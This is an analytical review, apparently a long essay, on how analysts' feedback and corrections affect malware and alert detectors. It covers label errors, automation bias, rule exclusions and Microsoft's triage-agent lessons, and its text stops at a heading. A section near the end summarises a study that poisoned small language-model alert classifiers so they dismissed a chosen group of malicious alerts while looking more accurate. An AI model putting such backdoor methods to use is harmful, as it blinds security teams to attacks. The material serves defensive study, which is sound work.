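*Explainable Boosting Classifier for Malware Detection and Local Explanation* (De Mello, Lemos and Simoni), a poster from a 2023 symposium, describes an additive model trained to recognise malicious Windows programs. The model caught 98% of the malware in the test, and 80% of its alerts were correct. The researchers used its curves to explain individual verdicts and did not report any edits. They were also considering combining it with models that people can't read. An expert could then edit only part of what determines the score.

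*Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (Kolicic, Caron and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of additive model on more than 11,000 web addresses, some of them used for phishing. The additive models had AUCs of 0.969 and 0.952, compared with 0.978 for an ordinary neural network, so an editable model would lose little accuracy on this task. One of them, an additive Gaussian process, also estimates how uncertain each feature's contribution is, which could help an expert see where a curve is based on too little data to trust.

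Kolicic and colleagues didn't let anyone edit the curves. They kept retraining the models as batches of 50 to 100 new addresses arrived. Retraining fits the curves to the labels again, so it could undo an expert's edit within a single batch. The medical cases didn't have this problem. To keep an edit, the expert would have to reapply it after each retraining, or the designers would have to build it into the training as a rule, such as a requirement that a curve never falls.

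## Do people's corrections make a model more accurate?

Corrections have clearly improved models trained on few labelled examples, but have mostly made little difference to models that already had plenty. GAM Changer's trials don't show whether editing made the models more accurate, because nobody compared the edited models with the originals on new cases. Other researchers have measured models before and after people corrected them, but the corrections were usually simpler, such as labelling items, removing words from a text classifier or filtering the training data. Few of these studies used specialists, and the only security study that described a working analyst had just one.

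### Feedback from a security analyst

Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*, used two weeks of records from more than two million computers. They split each computer's activity into half-hour windows and counted 23 kinds of event in each, such as failed logins and incoming remote-desktop connections. An isolation forest with 500 trees then ranked about 300 million windows by how unusual they were.

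A professional analyst investigated about 20 of the top-ranked windows a week, on top of ordinary duties. Each window came with the three counts that made it look most unusual, and the analyst could also consult much more detailed logs. After each batch, the software changed the weights in the trees, much as in Das and colleagues' method, and ranked the windows again. It ignored any window that the analyst couldn't decide on.

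| Batch | Round 1: real attacks | Round 1: false alarms | Round 2: real attacks | Round 2: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 2 | 23 |

The first round's apparent success involved only one type of attack. All 30 attacks were attempts to guess passwords for remote-desktop connections, and once the analyst had confirmed some of them, the software found others like them.

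To look for other attacks, the researchers started a second round from the original model and deliberately labelled the password guessing as a false alarm so that it would drop down the list. The analyst then found only three attacks among 53 windows, but these revealed a new type, port scanning, in which someone probes a network for ways in. The second round also showed that about 30 wrong labels can hide a whole type of attack, which an attacker could exploit.

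The study had no control group. The analyst might have found more password guessing just by working further down the original list, so we can't tell how much the feedback added. The table also counts half-hour windows, and one attack can span many of them. *Feedback Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) had earlier tested the same updating method on attacks staged by a red team, testers who act as attackers. In that test, feedback significantly reduced the time needed to identify malicious activity.

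*AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) did include a comparison without feedback. Its system picks a fixed number of user accounts for an analyst to investigate each day. It chooses half of them for their unusual behaviour, and a random forest trained on all the labels so far chooses the other half. The system then adds the day's labels to the training data and retrains overnight.

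A test of the system used three months of logs from an online platform, with 318 known attacks such as account takeovers and purchases with stolen cards. With 100 investigations a day, ranking accounts only by how unusual their behaviour was caught 42 attacks. Adding people's feedback raised this to 143, and also starting with 28 days of old labels raised it to 211.

The benefit of feedback took weeks to appear. With 200 investigations a day, the system did slightly worse with feedback than without it in the second and third weeks. By the twelfth week, it caught 87% of attacks with feedback and 8% without.

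However, the feedback apparently didn't come from analysts. Veeramachaneni and colleagues call the 12 weeks a simulation and don't mention any analysts taking part, so the labels were probably the platform's own records of reported attacks. An analyst would also have struggled to do 100 investigations a day, or 8,400 over the 12 weeks, which would take eight years at the pace of the analyst in the Microsoft study. Only about one in 59 of those investigations would have found an attack.

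The AI2 results therefore show how much correct labels help, which is an upper limit on what analysts could achieve. The same applies to the gains in the 2025 test of PROVX, which also had no human analysts.

### Choosing and weighting words

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) cites a study in which ordinary users advised a text classifier on which words matter. Their advice improved the classifier less than perfect advice did, and some training methods did worse with the users' advice than without any.

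EluciDebug, a 2015 tool, comes close to letting people edit weights by hand. It draws a bar for each word that a message classifier uses, and users can drag the bar up or down to change how strongly the word counts towards a topic. The software treats a raised bar as if the word had appeared more often in the training messages on that topic. It also rescales the change whenever the user labels more messages, so that retraining doesn't gradually weaken its effect.

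In a test of EluciDebug, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to teach a classifier to tell hockey messages from baseball messages. The classifier started with ten labelled messages. Forty participants could label messages and add, remove or reweight words, while the other 37 could only label messages.

People who could edit words built better classifiers than people who could only label messages, with an average F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.77. They also used far fewer labels, 47 on average compared with 182. But these classifiers used only a short list of words. When the tool's designers retrained them on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, with 0.94 compared with 0.87, and 0.94 was the best result in the study. This second comparison ignored the word edits, so it mainly shows the value of having about four times as many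 labels.

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment with 25 people who had studied or built machine learning models. The classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases. Each participant considered 56 words, one at a time, and saw examples of each word's use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it. On average, participants removed 28 of them.

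| Average F1 score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On the 100 reviews behind the scores on screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| On 2,500 other reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The drop on the other reviews is small enough to be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the editing achieved nothing. Wu and colleagues call the editing "largely a waste of time" for this task. But the participants saw the score on their screens rise by four points on average, so they probably believed they were helping.

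It went wrong gradually:

1. The tool trains one model with the word and one without it, and tests both on the same 100 reviews.
2. The two models disagree on a few reviews, partly by luck. The word "life" might happen to mislead the classifier on two of these reviews and hardly any others.
3. The participant sees a better score without "life" and removes it.
4. The tool retrains the classifier and moves on to the next word, which it tests on the same 100 reviews.
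5. After 56 words, the classifier has accumulated changes that were lucky for those reviews. The luck doesn't carry over to other reviews, but any useful information in the removed words is gone.

Each of these decisions looks reasonable when the participant makes it, but with only 100 reviews, chance alone can easily change a score by four points.

The score supported removing only about half of the words that participants removed, so they weren't just going by the score. In a separate experiment, 100 crowd workers judged words shown with made-up scores. How positive or negative a word sounded affected their decisions about three times as much as the score did. But knowing that "awful" suggests a bad review is little help to a classifier that has probably already learned this from the reviews.

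A security analyst could make the same mistake by adjusting a detector until it handled last week's alerts correctly. She would see fewer false alarms among those alerts whether or not the detector had become more accurate on new ones.

### When the model's own pattern comes back as new knowledge

A person can also reinforce a model's mistake by agreeing with it. Suppose a display lists "QQSV", the compiler's trace, as a strong sign of harmless software. An analyst who has never heard of it assumes the feature is meaningful and confirms that it is important. She has added no information, because all she knows about "QQSV" is what the display showed her. If the software records her answer as independent evidence, the detector will rely on the trace even more.

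Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data, since the same training examples count once through the model and again through the person. Their remedy is to work out how much the person must have known beyond what the screen showed. It assumes that people combine the two sources by Bayes' rule:

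odds of the person's answer = odds shown on the screen × strength of the person's own evidence

The odds are the probability that a feature matters divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. The software has the first two quantities and divides one by the other to get the third. A strength of 1 means the person has added nothing.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. The table shows three of its keywords. As an illustration, the last column gives the formula's result for the participants' average answers.

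| Keyword | Probability shown | Average answer | Strength of people's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 15 |
| line | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

For "best", people mostly repeated what they saw. If the software treated their answer as independent evidence, it would multiply odds of about 8 by odds of 9 and put the probability that the word matters at 99%. Correcting for this repetition keeps the probability at 90%. For "recommend", people disagreed strongly with the model, so their answer gets a lot of weight.

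The participants were 48 university students and researchers. They were not specialists, though anyone who shops online knows something about reviews. They used sliders to rate how relevant 70 keywords were. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimates for the other. The results exclude three people who rushed or skipped most of the questions.

The measure was the mean squared error on 4,649 new reviews, which is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual ratings:

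| Feedback | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From 23 people who didn't see the model's estimates | 1.749 |
| From 22 people who saw them | 1.744 |
| From the same 22 people, after the correction | 1.705 |

Using people's knowledge reduced the error by about 5%, and adding the correction increased the reduction to about 7%. The correction helped with the answers of all 22 people. On average, it helped more with those who said they had taken the model's estimates into account, as we would expect if the problem were that data was being used twice.

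The correction may go too far, however. People who never saw the model's estimates still partly agreed with them (a correlation of 0.33), presumably because words like "great" do matter and both the people's answers and the estimates reflected that. In the group that saw the estimates, the correlation was 0.46, and the correction cut it to about zero, so it seems to remove some independent agreement along with the copying. Daee and colleagues could have checked this by applying the same formula to the people who hadn't seen the estimates. If the error had fallen for that group too, something other than double use would explain part of the gain.

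The method also requires an exact numerical record of what the person saw. This is easy to get with a slider, but harder when an analyst has spent ten minutes taking in information from many charts on a dashboard.

### Health workers who edit the training data

A validation set can also be used twice. Daee and colleagues point out that it becomes a second training set if people act on the results. This is a serious problem for two studies that did recruit specialists, both in health care.

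The first study, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), asked 70 people to improve a model that predicts diabetes. They were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had all worked with diabetes patients. The model's data came from 768 women and had obvious flaws, including abnormally many zeros in several measurements. Participants could remove a measurement, set upper and lower limits for it, or choose from a list of automatic repairs. The software retrained the model after each set of changes.

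The study compared a dashboard that described the training data, one that described the model, and one that described both. With the combined dashboard, 89% of participants raised the model's accuracy above its starting level of 80%, compared with 59% and 40% in the other two groups. The paper attributes the 59% to the data dashboard, but its reported group sizes fit these percentages only if the two are swapped. Either way, the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show which of the simpler dashboards was better.

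The bigger problem is that participants had 15 minutes to raise the test score itself as high as possible, and were told to finish with the best version they had found. Luck alone can produce many successes this way. If each attempt had an even chance of raising the score, three attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one improvement. All three groups had this advantage, so the comparison between dashboards is still informative. But the 89% figure is poor evidence that the models would do better with new patients.

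In interviews with another 30 health workers, several said the model's list of important features didn't help them decide what to change. One participant had raised the score but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

The second study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), directly compared manual changes with automatic repairs. It randomly assigned 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some of them still in training, to one method or the other and gave each person ten minutes to improve a diabetes model.

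| | Manual changes | Automatic repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who beat the starting accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Average share of attempts that raised accuracy | 71% | 51% |

The difference in the first row is about six people, with 37 in each group, so it could be chance. But the final accuracies were also significantly higher in the manual group, so manual control probably helped people reach a higher score.

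One plausible reason is that health workers can spot impossible data. A nurse doesn't need statistics to know that a blood pressure of zero means someone failed to record it. This is new information for the model, unlike the fact that "awful" is a negative word.

Manual control may also have done better because it offers many more possible settings, which gives people more ways to fit the score by luck. Accuracy may be an unfair measure of the automatic repairs, too. One common repair adds artificial records for the smaller group, in this case people with diabetes. A model trained on the result may find more of the people with diabetes but also produce more false positives, which can lower its overall accuracy.

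Manual control also gave people more opportunity to make the model worse. Almost three in ten manual attempts failed to raise accuracy, and some lowered it, which made the participants involved more sceptical. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control over the training data can introduce bias or overfitting if AI experts don't check the results.

Participants' trust in their models can't replace such a check. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two methods, and participants who had built more accurate models didn't trust them significantly more.

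### How much the model has already learned

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested whether corrections matter more for a new model than for a mature one. Its 36 crowd workers looked at census records and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each worker labeled 20 records for a model that started with two examples, and another 20 for a model that had already received about 200 correct labels. The workers were given the records that each model classified with the least confidence.

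The new models improved by 12 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on what the workers could see. The mature models, which were already about 80% accurate, rose or fell by no more than 0.2 points. Twenty labels are a small addition to 200, so even perfect ones would have helped the mature models less. The workers also had harder cases to judge for the mature models. They labelled only 54–59% of those records correctly, not far above guessing, compared with 62–67% for the new models.

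Some workers saw only the record, some also saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. What they saw made no significant difference to how much the models improved, but it did affect the labels. Adding an explanation to the prediction helped people who were good at the task label more accurately, but made people who were bad at it more likely to accept wrong predictions. Their labels then went back into training, so the model was trained on its own mistakes as if a person had confirmed them.

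Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from computer simulations of people choosing words. They varied the dataset, the amount of training data and the type of model, and found no significant improvement on new examples overall. Choosing words helped in a few extreme set-ups, but only by slightly improving a bad model. They also cite earlier experiments in which advice about words improved classifiers trained on 50 documents or fewer.

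A commercial malware detector has learned from millions of files, so most general advice from an analyst will probably add little. She can add more when she knows something that the training data don't contain, such as who wrote the payroll program. She could also help with a new type of attack, as the Microsoft analyst did when confirming password guessing for a detector that had started with no labels. She is much less likely to improve the weight for a missing signature, because the training data already include huge numbers of both malicious and harmless unsigned files.

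## How do mistakes, bias and attackers get in through feedback?

A detector that learns from analysts' verdicts also learns from their mistakes. In the million-download network, analysts receive 99 real alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. If they dismiss 5% of the real ones, about five malicious files a day enter the training data as harmless, or about 150 a month. The detector also misses one malicious file a day, which nobody reviews. Attackers may also supply some wrong labels, since they benefit if the detector learns to treat their files as harmless.

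### How often do analysts get it wrong?

The 5% is an assumption, and it may be generous. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, says that analysts working under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. It attributes these figures only to operational data, so they are rough. This is what they would mean for a day's alerts in the download example:

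| | Analysts say malicious | Analysts say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts (99) | 84–89 | 10–15 |
| False alerts (about 1,000) | 200–300 | 700–800 |

The analysts would dismiss two or three times as many real attacks as the 5% assumption implies. The bottom left cell is worse, because false alarms outnumber real ones so heavily that about 70–78% of the files they confirmed as malicious would be harmless. In practice, analysts who see ten false alarms for every real one probably dismiss alerts more readily than this, so they would confirm fewer harmless files but also dismiss more real attacks.

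Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe Cisco's system for detecting attacks on language models. They consider labels for harmless data unworkable if their error rate exceeds the detector's target false-positive rate. The labels in the download example seem to meet this standard, with 300 errors among 999,900 harmless files (0.03%) against a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but all 300 errors are on files that the detector already wrongly flags, where correct labels matter most.

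Good measurements of analysts' errors are scarce. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which offers a simulated alert system for experiments, notes that researchers had published little quantitative data on analysts' performance. It also cites evidence that people do worse at monitoring tasks when real events are rare and false alarms are common. Both conditions are normal in security. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13 a day, were real attacks.

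In the same centre, 49% of the alerts correctly matched the activity they were designed to detect, but the activity had a business reason. One analyst might reasonably label such an alert false because it needs no action, while another labels it correct because the detector worked as intended. If both labels go into the same field, the training data will contain contradictions even though neither analyst misunderstood the event.

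Many alerts may get no verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* counts these separately from alerts that analysts label wrongly. Suppose analysts have time for only 100 of the 1,100 alerts, chosen at random, and the software records the rest as harmless. About 90 malicious files a day would then enter the training data with the wrong label, far more than analysts would mislabel by mistake.

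### Do analysts defer to the detector?

An analyst usually sees the detector's verdict before giving her own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may follow incorrect advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If an analyst defers in either way, training on her labels amounts to the double use of data described earlier.

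Explaining an AI's answer doesn't necessarily keep people from over-relying on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. A security analyst can quickly check whether a file has a signature, but she may need hours to check whether a piece of code is malicious.

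Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed an important 25% cut-off to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate must have been higher when a correct expert received wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

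Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found some bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

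This is moderately reassuring for security, where the analysts are experts and the task is real. But an analyst with 1,000 alerts to clear has good reason to hurry. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners on how trust signals affect decisions about alerts, but leaves running it to future work.

### Can a detector improve despite its reviewers' mistakes?

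Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, give the best reason not to worry too much about honest mistakes. They tested a detector on 1.1 million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years, and retrained it every week. The detector was a weighted sum, and each program got its training label in one of these ways:

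1. If enough antivirus products detected the program, it counted as malicious.
2. If they didn't but the current detector gave it a very high score, it also counted as malicious.
3. Reviewers judged some of the remaining programs, up to a fixed budget.
4. Every program that the reviewers didn't reach counted as harmless.

Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers. A perfect reviewer gave each program the label that antivirus products supported at least eight months after the program appeared. An imperfect reviewer recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless programs. The table shows how much malware the detector caught while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless programs.

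| Reviews per day | Reviewers | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 72% |
| 10 | Perfect | 77% |
| 80 | Perfect | 89% |
| 80 | Imperfect | 82% |

Eighty imperfect reviews a day helped more than ten perfect ones, but the mistakes wiped out seven of the 17 percentage points that perfect reviewers would have added. Part of the loss may come from how the system weighted labels. It counted a reviewer's "harmless" label ten times as much as usual, because a single correction would otherwise have had little effect. Wrongly clearing a piece of malware therefore did more harm than not reviewing it.

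The simulated mistakes were also random, so a reviewer was as likely to miss one piece of malware as any other. Miller and colleagues left the comparison with real reviewers to future work. Real analysts presumably find some attacks much harder to recognise than others, so they will tend to miss the same kinds of file.

### Why it matters which labels are wrong

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why random mistakes are fairly harmless. Suppose that each label has the same chance η of being wrong, and that η is below one half. A detector disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the detector is wrong, or because the label is wrong and the detector is right. Adding the two probabilities gives:

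disagreement with the labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate

The more mistakes a detector really makes, the more it disagrees with the labels. Here are two invented detectors:

| Labels flipped at random | Disagreement of a detector with 2% true error | Disagreement of a detector with 10% true error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 42% |

The better detector still scores higher when 40% of the labels are wrong, but its lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.6, so it takes more data to tell which detector is better. The number of examples needed to guarantee a good choice grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of wrong labels. Compared with error-free labels, that means about 1.6 times as many examples when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are. Large security companies can often collect that much data.

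This result depends on the errors being spread evenly. Suppose eight of the 99 real alerts each day come from one malware family, and analysts mislabel five alerts a day. If they make these mistakes at random, about 5% of each family's labels are wrong, and the detector can still learn that all the families are malicious. If all five mistakes fall on the one family, five of its eight alerts are labeled harmless, and a detector that fits the labels as well as possible will let the family through. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so it won't reveal the difference.

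Diochnos calculates that if a model makes a separate decision about each group of items, mislabelling slightly more than half of a group is enough to reverse the decision. To make such a model wrong about 1% of all items, someone would need to change just over 0.5% of the labels. Real detectors share weights between groups, so correct labels on similar files would offer some protection.

A detector with a strict threshold could fail with fewer wrong labels. If 30% of a malware family's files are labelled "harmless", a detector that has learned the labels accurately gives the family's files a 0.7 probability of being malicious. That is enough to count as malicious in Diochnos's result, but a detector that raises an alert only above 0.9 would miss them.

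Diochnos also cites a proof that hostile errors need not be worse than random ones. If chance determines which labels an adversary may change, a learning algorithm needs no more examples than it would with random errors, even if the adversary decides each time whether to change the label. The danger comes from an adversary being able to choose which examples to mislabel. An honest analyst can accidentally cause the same damage, for example by assuming that every alert about a remote-support tool comes from a technician's legitimate work.

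### Attacks that nobody reviews

The detector misses one malicious file a day, which could cause this kind of concentrated error. If the designers treat files without alerts as harmless, these misses add another 30 wrong labels a month. That is fewer than the 150 from mistaken dismissals, but these labels may do more harm because they fall on malware that the detector already recognises poorly. Every label for a malware family would be wrong if the detector always missed that family.

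Miller and colleagues measured how much such errors reduce detection. Antivirus products miss a lot of new malware at first and detect more of it later. Among programs with more than one scan, 29.6% had gained at least five detections by the last scan, while only 0.25% had lost that many. The errors in early labels are therefore almost all missed malware. Without reviewers, a detector trained on the labels available at the time caught 72% of malware, compared with 91% for one trained on the later labels.

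The same study shows that some of these errors correct themselves over time. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 76% of malware using the labels available at the time. It would have caught 80% if the correct label had arrived four weeks after each program appeared, and 84% if it had arrived after one week. Miller and colleagues call these upper limits, because antivirus products can take longer than that to recognise some malware. Malware written to attack a single company may never reach the antivirus firms.

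Analysts can also look at files that raised no alert. Miller and colleagues' reviewers saw only programs that the antivirus products had not detected, starting with those that the detector scored as most suspicious. When reviewers saw the programs with the least certain scores first, a common approach, the detection rate was 17 percentage points lower, roughly the same as with no reviewers. Unreviewed programs counted as harmless, so a review changed a label only if it found malware. Swanda and colleagues have people check near-misses as well as detections. Neither approach would find an attack that the detector scores as completely ordinary.

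### Learning from dismissed alerts

Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, describe a system that looks for unusual logons and has experts write rules that sort them into types of threat. A classifier then learns from the results. Alerts that experts dismiss become a category called "expected", so that the classifier can recognise recurring false alarms. The system takes no action on anything in this category except to include it in periodic reports. Ghantasala and colleagues warn that such a feedback loop can reinforce its own mistakes if experts dismiss the wrong alerts.

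They tested a simplified version on records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team had staged attacks. The test covered 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day), 60 of which included red-team activity. An analyst who reviewed the ten most unusual user-days on each date would have seen only seven of the 60, leaving the other 53 in the data uncorrected.

The classifier then labelled six of those seven "expected". To see how it would handle new threats, Ghantasala and colleagues also added artificial attacks to the records and left one type at a time out of the training data. The classifier could decline to name a category if an event looked unfamiliar, and it declined for 93% of the unseen reconnaissance, in which someone explores many machines. But it labelled 60% of the unseen password guessing "expected", and 83% of the "low-and-slow" attacks, which involve only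 a few logons at night.

The "expected" examples in this test were all correctly labelled. They were the most unusual of the harmless user-days, and stood in for alerts that an analyst would rightly dismiss. Even correct dismissals can therefore teach a classifier to ignore attacks that resemble them. Mistaken dismissals would presumably make this worse, but Ghantasala and colleagues didn't test this by running the loop for several rounds. Their results for unseen attacks rest on only 40 artificial examples of each type, and they say they haven't shown the system to be effective.

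### Corrections that nobody removes

The errors that analysts see are mostly false alarms, so their corrections mostly make a detector raise fewer alerts. Dhananjeyan and U measured this in nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. People write these rules by hand, so the study doesn't show how a trained classifier would change, but the analysts' motives are similar.

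One rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software kept triggering it, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people, from the rule. This was sensible, but the exclusion applies in every situation, and the rule includes no guidance on when to reconsider it.

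Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Anyone can add an exclusion to stop a false alarm, but to remove one safely, a maintainer has to know why it was added and whether that reason still applies. Dhananjeyan and U also point out that someone is responsible for adding exclusions but nobody is responsible for removing them.

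An old exclusion can still be right, and a high survival rate would be good news if maintainers had checked each exclusion. But they don't seem to prioritize the riskiest ones. The rules cover 329 attack techniques, 84 of which have only one rule. An exclusion in one of those rules could leave a technique with no working detection, but such exclusions lasted about as long as the others.

Attackers can exploit some of these honest corrections. Among exclusions that refer to a file's name or location, an attacker without special access to the computer could trigger 64.1% by giving a program a suitable name.

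### Deliberately false feedback

An attacker can also try to supply wrong labels. This might take only a few, since about 30 labels were enough to push a whole type of attack down the rankings in Siddiqui and colleagues' study. How easy this is depends on who gives the feedback. A company's analysts are a small group of known employees, so an outsider would need a stolen account or an accomplice. A spam filter that learns from its users is more exposed, because spammers can open email accounts and press "not spam" themselves.

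*Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a visual tool for studying how poisoning affects a model. The user loads a model and its training data, chooses an item to target and runs a known attack. The tool then compares the original model with the poisoned one. One view shows the change in overall performance, and others show which items were classified differently, how the false examples altered the features, and which neighbours influenced an item's new classification.

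In a case study, an attack meant to make a spam filter generally unreliable lowered its recall from 0.90 to 0.81, nearly doubling the share of items it missed. The messages that changed class were very close to the boundary between spam and ordinary email, so a small shift was enough to reclassify them. The tool also showed that attacking another target would have done less damage but needed 40% fewer false examples. This helps a designer see which attacks would take little effort.

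Ma and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. Most people who press "not spam" know far less. A designer also can't use the tool to find out whether real feedback contains false labels, because it only shows the effects of attacks the designer chooses to simulate.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested whether a poisoned alert classifier could look like an improvement. They trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to sort artificial security alerts into malicious and harmless. The clean data contained 1,000 alerts, 150 of them malicious. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a chosen group, all labelled harmless.

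| | Overall accuracy: Llama | Overall accuracy: Qwen | Chosen alerts dismissed: Llama | Chosen alerts dismissed: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean training | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned training | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The poisoned models dismissed all the chosen malicious alerts, which Karlsen and Eilertsen describe as a perfect, reliable backdoor. Yet a security team that compared these models only with the untrained ones would see a huge improvement.

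The poisoned models may simply have learned to call every alert harmless. About 85% of the clean alerts were harmless, so such a model would score about 85% and would also dismiss all the chosen alerts. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen model scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model had flagged every alert and the poisoned ones had flagged none. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many of the other malicious alerts the poisoned models caught, so we can't tell whether the models had learned to ignore only the chosen group or everything.

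The warning about accuracy holds either way, but the experiment is weak evidence that a small amount of false feedback can create a hidden, narrow blind spot. The false labels covered 40% of the malicious alerts in the combined data, far more than the 5% in the download example. They were also part of a prepared training set, whereas an attacker working through analysts' feedback would need to get each false label past the people who normally give the verdicts.

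## Which safeguards can keep a correction from doing harm?

Microsoft sells an AI agent, the Security Alert Triage Agent, that analysts can correct in ordinary language. It began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced that the phishing agent was generally available. Microsoft has since extended it to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, but the documentation says analysts can give feedback only on email alerts. Microsoft (2026) claims that its Triage Agent, probably the same product, can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue.

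### One correction, step by step

Suppose the payroll firm's IT department emails the five accountants a link to version 2 of the program, and one of them reports the email as phishing. The agent investigates and agrees with the accountant. It marks the alert as a real attack and leaves it open for an analyst, who knows that the email is genuine. Her correction goes through these steps:

1. She reads the agent's explanation, changes the verdict to "false positive" and writes down her reason.
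2. If she only saves this, the software records it for auditing and the agent learns nothing.
3. If she chooses to teach the agent, it rewrites her reason as a "lesson", a guideline for judging later emails, and shows her the result.
4. The software checks that her reason is relevant to this email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback on a similar one. If the check fails, an error message explains why and she can rewrite her reason.
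5. She saves the lesson, which goes into the agent's memory.
6. When a similar email arrives, the agent treats the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.
7. An administrator can look up the lesson later, along with the analyst's name, her original words and the date, and reject it. The agent then stops using it.

The documentation doesn't describe any change to the model's weights. A lesson is a piece of text that the agent consults, so an administrator can remove it without retraining anything. But nobody can list in advance which emails a lesson will affect, because the agent decides each time what counts as similar. An exception for a single file doesn't have this problem.

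The wording matters a great deal, because feedback such as "Emails about payroll updates are legitimate" would help any attacker who had heard of the program. Writing that such emails must come from the IT department's address and link to the firm's own server would be safer, because an email that meets both conditions can still look suspicious for other reasons. Microsoft gives six examples of well-written feedback, and all of them follow this approach, describing what a genuine email must look like or what counts as phishing. None shows how to write an exception for a false alarm, though false alarms are the errors that reach analysts.

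Microsoft describes the checks in step 4 as basic. They compare the feedback with the current email and with earlier feedback. The documentation doesn't mention testing the lesson on past emails to see which other verdicts it would change. An analyst with the same permissions as the agent can also change the verdict, write the reason and approve the lesson without a second person.

Removing a lesson is harder than adding one, because only someone with the Security Administrator role can reject it. An analyst who notices that her own lesson was a mistake may have to ask someone else to withdraw it. The conflict check can make this worse, because if a wrong lesson is added first, the software will block a correct one that conflicts with it until somebody rejects the wrong one. The exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules accumulated for a similar reason.

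Users may also misunderstand when the agent learns. *Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR* (Graewer, 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes the agent as learning from analysts' confirmations and overrides, but according to the documentation, the agent does not learn from an override alone.

### What Microsoft's trial tested

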